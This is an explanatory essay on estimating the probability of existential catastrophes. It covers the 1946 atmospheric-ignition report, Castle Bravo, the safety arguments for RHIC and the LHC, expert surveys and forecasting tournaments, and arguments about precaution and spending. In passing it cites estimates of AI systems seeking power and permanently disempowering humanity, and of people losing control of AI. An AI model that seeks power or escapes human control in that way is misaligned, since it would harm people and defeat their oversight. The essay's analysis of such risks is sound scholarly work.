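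Technological systems can also make catastrophes less likely or less severe. Astronomers have found more than 90 percent of the large asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. Spacecraft can warn of a solar storm before the worst of it arrives, which gives grid operators time to prepare. Railways and ships bring food to regions where the harvest has failed, and famine kills a far smaller share of the world's population than it did a century ago. Failures also lead people to invest in protection. After its grid failed in 1989, for example, Quebec's electricity company strengthened it against solar storms.

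Deaths from famine have long been declining, but they could also decline for a time in a fragile world, so the record does not settle the dispute. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 5 percent chance of a failed harvest every year. Without trade, each region goes hungry about once in 20 years. With trade and some spare food, there may be a general famine only if at least five harvests fail together, or about once in 16,000 years. Trade makes all ten regions much safer against these failures. But if they also come to depend on the same fertiliser plants or shipping lanes, one failure can harm them all at once, and a long run of good years is little evidence of how likely that is.

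Manheim's reasoning is most convincing about stockpiles and backups that benefit everyone but that nobody in particular has a reason to pay for. It is less convincing as a claim about where all technological development must lead, because Korkali and colleagues' results show that closer connections can make a system safer, and governments can require companies to keep reserves. Whether fragility grows faster than protection depends on the system, and the answer may differ between power grids and software.

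Even a worldwide collapse of electricity and industry would probably leave many survivors. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before farmers had tractors or synthetic fertiliser, and the modelled harvests without industrial inputs are more than half of today's. Conditions could be much worse if the collapse came with a war or a volcanic winter, and many people might have to relearn how to farm without machines. But the collapse alone is unlikely to cause extinction. It could be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors or their descendants never recovered.

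Baum reports that Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, consider full recovery very likely in most cases. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic in a more detailed analysis. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible. But they would have lost much of the tacit skill needed to run one, and people have already extracted much of the most accessible coal and oil.

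Baum discusses a suggestion by the physicist Robert Loper that a civilisation has only a limited time between major solar storms to protect its electrical systems or expand beyond its home planet. If it failed, storms every few centuries might make it collapse repeatedly. However, a storm in 1921 was about as strong as the one in 1859, and it did not destroy civilisation, even though power grids already existed. Societies now depend much more heavily on electricity, but they can also prepare for storms.

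The likelihood of recovery matters a great deal when comparing collapse with extinction. If a hazard were 50 times as likely to cause collapse as extinction, and one collapse in 20 were permanent, permanent collapse would be two and a half times as likely as extinction. If only one in 1,000 were permanent, extinction would be 20 times as likely as permanent collapse. Nobody can estimate the share of collapses that would be permanent from past cases, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

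## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

When there are no past cases to count, scientists can sometimes use known physics to calculate whether a disaster is possible. Otherwise they extrapolate from smaller events, break the disaster into steps, or ask people for their judgement. The less a method relies on known mechanisms, the more its estimates vary and the harder they are to check.

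### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the bomb's designers investigated this possibility. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy, the reaction could spread around the world.

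Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere because the bomb would not create the necessary temperature and pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled that he and Robert Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that they needed more experiments. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements.

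Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that would escape as X-rays, which pass easily through air. Since they did not know the fusion rate, they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could supply. In one version of the calculation, they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps most nuclei apart. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

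The argument is strong because it holds as long as the true fusion rate is no higher than the exaggerated value. However, the margin of safety narrowed at very high temperatures, and the calculation covered only the reactions and ways of spreading that the three had thought of. They admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

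That work supported the report's conclusion. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton explosion and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

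The 1946 report gave no probability of disaster. In a 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, however, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this figure in the report. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

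### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the report, weapons designers from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, under the name Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, and it produced 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess had been 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

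The bomb used a new solid fuel that contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and this reaction supplied much of the extra energy. The designers understood the nuclear physics but left this reaction out of their model.

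The Bravo team's range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for errors in the processes they had included, so it did not protect against a reaction they had left out. The calculation for the atmosphere was safer in one respect, because it only had to show that losses exceeded an exaggerated gain, while the Bravo team had to predict an actual yield. But an overlooked reaction could have undermined either calculation.

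### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven in New York State. Critics feared it might create a "strangelet", a tiny lump of hypothetical strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet that survived long enough could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow until it consumed the Earth.

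Wit Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory alone was enough to dismiss the danger, since strangelets small enough for a collider to make should be too unstable to do harm. They also used Hut and Rees's argument that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon without turning it into strange matter.

Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon only partly resemble those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so the products move fast and may break apart before they can settle in surrounding matter. Beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave slow products. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and new stars would later absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, stars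 would explode more often than astronomers observe.

Dar and colleagues used this to derive an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance that RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation. Busza and colleagues gave limits ranging from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were. Both groups at first presented these limits as reassuring enough even without the theoretical arguments.

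Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that the limits were not small when the possible loss was the whole world. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. In an earlier draft, Busza and colleagues had said that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But over that time, their yearly limit of 1 in 500 million adds up to about 1, so it does not rule out a high probability of destroying the planet.

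Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks after Kent's criticism and relied on theory instead. But as Kent understood it, the US government had based its authorisation of the experiments partly on the original draft, and Brookhaven was still directing the public to that version in 2003.

Kent stressed that the figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the real risk could be far lower or zero, and he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He objected that nobody had decided beforehand how small a risk had to be. For comparison, he looked at radiation rules, under which governments pay to prevent even very small numbers of expected deaths. Without counting future generations, he calculated that consistency with those rules would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year, or roughly one expected death every 170,000 years. Over ten years, the main limit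 from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher than that standard allows.

Probably no safety study could meet that standard. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent noted that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right, but that when the world is at stake even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high". He wanted a second group of experts assigned to look for flaws in the case for safety.

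### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The catastrophe can happen either while the argument is sound or while it is unsound, and never both, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

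P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. In a hypothetical example, that chance is one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

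The same correction can reduce a high estimate. An argument might put the chance of disaster at 50 percent but have a one in five chance of being flawed. If the risk is 1 percent when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 40 percent. Model uncertainty is therefore a reason for alarm only when an argument has put a risk extremely low, as with colliders.

The estimate then depends on P(not A) and P(X | not A), which nobody can measure directly. To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. Dar and colleagues' argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance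 of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3 percent.

Errors can also enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a gap in theory, as nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed either of the last two errors.

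These rates are at best a rough guide, because medical papers and drug charts are very different from a safety review that specialists have examined for years, and many mistakes do not affect a conclusion. The definition of a mistake also has to be the same when estimating how often reports contain one and how often one hides a disaster. Suppose one report in ten contains some mistake and one mistake in 10,000 hides a disaster. The product is 1 in 100,000. Counting only serious mistakes, which might occur in one report in 1,000 and hide a disaster one time in 100, gives the same result. But combining the first definition's error rate with the second's chance of hiding a disaster would give 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high.

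Ord and colleagues also cite the RHIC studies as a real example of a flawed argument. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument to account for the observation selection effect. If Thomas is right that no correction was needed, the flaw was not serious, and Ord and colleagues lose the best example from collider physics.

The other number, P(X | not A), is the risk that remains if the argument fails, and it depends on what else people know. There is no plausible way that dropping a pencil could end the world, even though nobody can prove that it won't, and keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to do so. If a calculation about black holes in a collider failed, the evidence from cosmic rays would still stand, but there might be little evidence left if an argument about an engineered germ that nobody has ever released failed.

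In 2008 Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They assumed, for illustration, that people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. On those assumptions, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without further argument.

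Several independent arguments can reduce this uncertainty. According to the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), any black holes should evaporate almost at once. If some were stable, cosmic rays should have made similar ones that stopped inside planets and stars, yet those planets and stars have survived. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano developed this defence in detail, including the case of black holes that did not evaporate. If three arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 100,000.

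*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano told an Oxford conference the probability of a black-hole disaster was less than 1 in 10^40. That figure may be reasonable as a statement about what follows from accepted physics, but treating it as the overall probability would require near-perfect confidence in the physics and in everyone who applied it.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to the paper in which they introduced it. They suppose a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the original figure of one in a billion should stand. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the original figure.

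### Extrapolating and multiplying

For terrorism, pandemics and war, researchers can study smaller past disasters and extend the pattern to larger ones. In a hypothetical example, an attack that kills at least 1,000 people happens once every 50 years. If attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one that killed all 8 billion people would happen once every 400 million years. If they are only about three times as rare, it would happen once every 140,000 years. A few dozen past attacks might fit both patterns about equally well.

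The extrapolation also assumes that the largest disasters happen for the same reasons as small ones. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably predict almost no risk of extinction. But that trend would describe present systems, and people worry about future ones.

Another method is to divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the possibility that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave six conditions probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Their product is about 5 percent.

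Dividing the problem into steps lets people see which one they disagree with, but the result is still imprecise because small changes in the probabilities compound. Lowering all six by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6 percent, and raising them by ten points (capping the last at 100) increases it to almost 13 percent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The method also leaves out any route to disaster that does not go through the chosen steps, much as the Castle Bravo model left out the lithium-7 reaction.

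### Asking experts and forecasters

The steps in such a calculation are matters of judgement, and many of the best-known estimates of extinction risk come from asking people directly. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate was a 19 percent chance that humans would be extinct by 2100. Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied as the most likely causes, at 5 percent each.

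In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. He described these figures as rough and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The fossil record supports the natural figure, but Ord had written in the abstract of an earlier talk, *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?* (2015), that it is "very difficult to put upper or lower bounds" on the human-made risks.

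The largest attempt to organise such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, split almost evenly between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Over four stages, they made forecasts about topics including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and tried to persuade one another. Nobody could be rewarded after an extinction they had correctly predicted, so on the long-term questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

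The table shows the median estimates from the survey and the tournament, along with Ord's personal estimates. The medians are for human extinction by 2100, while Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe within a century, which also includes permanent collapse.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
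| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |

The 2008 and 2020 totals are similar, but the reasons for them differ. The Oxford group had ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first, while Ord gave nanotechnology no separate figure. Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of about 300, and Ord's broader definition probably explains only a small part of that gap.

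The two groups in the tournament had months to share evidence but barely moved towards each other, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the results. The superforecasters may have been right to start from how rarely predicted catastrophes happen, but the specialists may have known more about the mechanisms. Specialists in extinction are also a selected group, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it or attend a conference about it.

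### How the forecasts fared

The tournament also included short-term questions so that its organisers could later compare the specialists with the superforecasters. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. These 38 questions covered AI benchmarks, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups did about equally well on them overall.

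Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to AI outcomes that later occurred, while superforecasters had given them 9.7 percent. One of these outcomes was an AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had put the chance at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

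These results weaken the superforecasters' estimate for AI to the extent that it relied on slow progress, but they do not show that the specialists' 3 percent is correct. Someone could expect rapid progress and still expect people to keep control of AI, and no question that closed by 2025 tested whether they would. The AI questions were also few and closely related, so the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models alone could have caused several of the errors.

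### Comparing the methods

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) reviewed how researchers had estimated such probabilities. They collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use them, and their usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method. A survey is easy to run and can cover any hazard, but its rigour depends on what the respondents know. A detailed physical model can be rigorous but useless for a technology nobody has designed yet.

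In a reply introduced by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum argued that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility because careful work takes time and money. In response, Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this but thought the field could easily improve both. The simplest improvements require little time or money. Researchers can state which event they mean, by what date, and where each number came from. The Oxford survey and Ord's book are harder to compare because they lack a shared definition.

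In *Extinction of the Human Species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed possible causes of extinction and expert judgements about them, and found that all the causes would require events that are unprecedented or have been extremely unlikely in the past. He describes the result as "deep uncertainty", a term for situations in which people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. There is less uncertainty about asteroids, because astronomers can count craters and track objects in space, and the main doubt is how many people would survive an impact. With an advanced AI system or a new pathogen, researchers are uncertain about the threat itself as well as its effects.

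### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that it will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". People can usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a well-tested theory, such as the laws that govern an asteroid's path. They argue that neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates express only personal judgement.

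They also doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events. A simple calculation supports this doubt. The tournament's two median estimates for AI were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. If one forecaster gave the first probability to each of 100 unrelated events and another gave the second, the chance that none of them happens would be about 5 percent if the first forecaster were right and about 68 percent if the second were. A hundred comparable cases would therefore begin to show who was better. Human extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after even one case.

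The usual reply is that a government that ignores the numbers still acts on an unstated estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials either, only their understanding of the rocket. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is "no alternative to working with these rough materials". Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, added that if nobody can estimate the risk, critics of regulation cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse.

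Narayanan and Kapoor's own opening example supports the reply. They observe that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. That is sensible, but it depends on judging an invasion very unlikely without any past frequency or tested theory of alien behaviour. Their objection is more convincing when someone treats 3 percent as a measurement, for example by entering it in a budget calculation next to the death rate from road accidents.

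Experts can also express uncertainty without giving a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available about an AI catastrophe, but recommends that officials use other tools alongside probabilities. One established approach, evidence theory, lets experts leave part of their belief uncommitted. An expert might assign 2 percent to a catastrophe and 70 percent to its absence, and leave the remaining 28 percent uncommitted, which puts the probability between 2 and 30 percent. Another expert with better evidence might give a range of 14 to 18 percent. Both might say 16 percent if asked for one number, although the first expert has much more to learn.

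## Why uncertain probabilities are held to call for more caution, and what caution costs

An official who hears that the chance of a catastrophe is between 2 and 30 percent still has to decide what to do. Many researchers hold that such uncertainty is a reason for more caution. Their arguments rest on different assumptions and justify different amounts of caution. Caution also has a downside, because a technology that might cause a disaster might also save lives.

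### What insurance would be worth

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The Future of Humanity Institute used it in 2014 to estimate how much it would be worth paying each year to insure the world against a technological catastrophe:

1. The world produced about $70 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes later income worth less today, a constant yearly income that lasts forever is worth the yearly amount divided by 0.03. That gives about $2,300 trillion, which the brief describes as more than $2,000 trillion.
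2. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent is 0.1 percent a year.
3. The brief assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value, or about $200 trillion.
4. A 0.1 percent chance of losing $200 trillion is an expected loss of $200 billion a year.

That was about 0.3 percent of world output. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions, as the table shows.

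| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None (without rounding) | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $140 billion |
| Output grows by 2% a year | $700 billion |
| Risk of 1% over the century | $23 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything | $2.3 trillion |

The institute considered its figure conservative because it left out people's dislike of risk and the value of science, art and moral progress. But $200 billion is the value of removing the risk completely, which no known policy would do. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $2 billion a year. The calculation therefore supports giving the problem attention more than it supports funding any particular remedy. Cremer and Kemp object to the method itself because they think expected values are hard to justify when the probabilities are so uncertain, and that using them moves the field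 away from best practice in disaster research and climate science.

The brief also explains why nobody buys this insurance. Protection against a global catastrophe benefits every country, including those that pay nothing. A self-interested country that would suffer 5 percent of the loss would pay for a safety measure only if the worldwide benefit were at least 20 times the cost. Regulation also imposes visible costs on a few companies, which have a reason to lobby against it, while its benefits are spread thinly and largely unnoticed.

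### Future generations

The institute's calculation counts the future as discounted income, but another argument counts the people who would live in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all later lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to be born, assuming a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and a humanity that lasted ten million years. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives.

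Some philosophers reject this step because they do not think never being born harms anyone. David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully, but he still disputes the conclusion. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that a high level of risk can make preventing extinction less valuable.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

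v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

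fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because, when the risk is high, a proportional cut prevents extinction more often but preserves a shorter future. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Half a century of human life is extremely valuable, but far less so than Sagan's 500 trillion lives. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

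Reducing risk is worth more if future centuries are better than this one, but it is still worth less under more pessimistic estimates of risk. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent, and nearly 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent.

The result changes most if the danger is temporary. Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that humanity might pass through safely. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, cutting it by 10 percent now is worth about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth only three centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first should spend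 heavily on survival, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If powerful technology is what makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. He considers hopes that humanity will become wiser vague. Greater international unity, for example, would give governments a reason to protect more people. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so unity could make safety at most about 20 times as important to them. He also doubts that rich societies will buy enough safety, partly because safety research can be dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to send one towards it.

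However, the 10 percent cut can be very valuable even if people aren't confident that the risk will fall. A one in ten chance that the 160-century case is right adds about 16 centuries to the cut's value. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* also says that even a constant risk might be far lower than the commonly used 0.1 percent a year. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally believable, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years instead of 1,000. Removing a fixed amount of risk is then more valuable, though a proportional cut is still worth fv.

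Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who think the risk is high, expect it to remain high and still call its reduction astronomically valuable. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies further errors that inflate such claims, including treating a reduction in this century's risk as a reduction in the risk over all future time. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion years at a constant risk, humanity would need that risk to be below about 1 in 700,000 per century.

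### Counting only people alive today

The case for spending on safety may not depend on counting future generations. The economist Charles Jones leaves them out of his main calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

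Safety spending might remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model in which AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and half of that risk remains however much is spent. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The optimal spending in this model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, the optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, although it was zero in about a third of them.

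These results seem too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and reduces the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones values the remaining life of an average person ten years from now at roughly 120 years of consumption, after discounting, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one in the cost. If both covered the same period, the baseline assumptions would justify spending only once the initial risk exceeded about 2.4 percent. That is still below the 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers typically gave in a survey Jones cites, though their answers were not limited to the next ten years.

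The simpler calculation still holds. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income, and it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Nobody knows whether any available programme would reduce the risk that much. But the argument does not depend on any view about people who do not yet exist, and it applies to pandemics as well as to AI.

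### Losses that allow no second try

Nobody can learn from a terminal mistake, and an expected-loss calculation leaves this out when it counts a catastrophe as one very large loss. Beckstead and Ord therefore want governments to investigate existential risks while the evidence is still speculative. If a mistake would be permanent and more information is on the way, it can also be worth waiting, even when going ahead looks profitable. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

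Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Using it now has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose also that a year of research would show whether the technology is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. People who wait will use it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. If people could instead withdraw the technology after an accident and lose only 100, using it now would be worth 95 − 5, or 90, which is more than waiting is worth.

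The example depends on learning something during the year. If the research revealed nothing, people would face the same gamble later with less to gain. Researchers can learn much about mirror bacteria from mirror molecules, so waiting has a clear purpose there. It is less clear how much anyone can learn about a highly capable AI system before building something close to it.

Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in their case study of geoengineering that doing nothing is also a decision. It can be irreversible too. People who die during a year's delay in developing a cure cannot be brought back, and a ban strong enough to last for centuries might be as hard to undo as an invention.

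### Seat belts and burdens of proof

Price reports that Jaan Tallinn uses seat belts to argue that precautions can make sense without certainty. People wear seat belts even though an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help in one. Price concedes that belts occasionally make things worse. He adds that people sometimes don't wear them because caution seems uncool, and he suspects that worrying about catastrophe has a similar image problem.

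Wearing a seat belt is a poor comparison for halting research, because a driver who wears one can still make the journey. Engineers can also measure how well belts work from records of huge numbers of crashes, but no such records exist for protection against an unprecedented technology. And a driver who dislikes belts can leave one off without endangering everyone else, so the comparison doesn't help with disagreements between countries.

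Price later argued more generally in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals and courts already adjust the burden of proof in this way. Emergency departments examine many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so serious, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. For AI that might threaten the human species, Price suggests a crude upper limit of a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe, similar to the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

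With 8 billion people alive, even that limit would allow 800 expected deaths. But Price's principle is mostly about what deserves serious attention. Someone can accept a low bar for investigating a risk while wanting much stronger evidence before supporting a ban.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved that harm will occur. Three versions apply specifically to catastrophe, and they differ in how much they let people weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers.

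In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when an action could threaten humanity's existence, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. He thought technology had become so powerful that people might not be able to correct their mistakes in time. He accepted that people may gamble with their own savings, but held that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humankind, which also belongs to people not yet born. He did not think hopes of a better future justified that gamble, because humanity can live without the greatest goods but could not survive the greatest evils.

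The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong precautionary principles because action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both. In 2007 he then proposed a narrower "catastrophic harm" principle. In its mildest form, regulators calculate the expected loss from unlikely catastrophes, which people often neglect. In a stronger form, they pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they insure a house. In the strongest form, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Sunstein reserved maximin for cases where nobody can assign probabilities and avoiding the catastrophe would not itself impose extreme costs.

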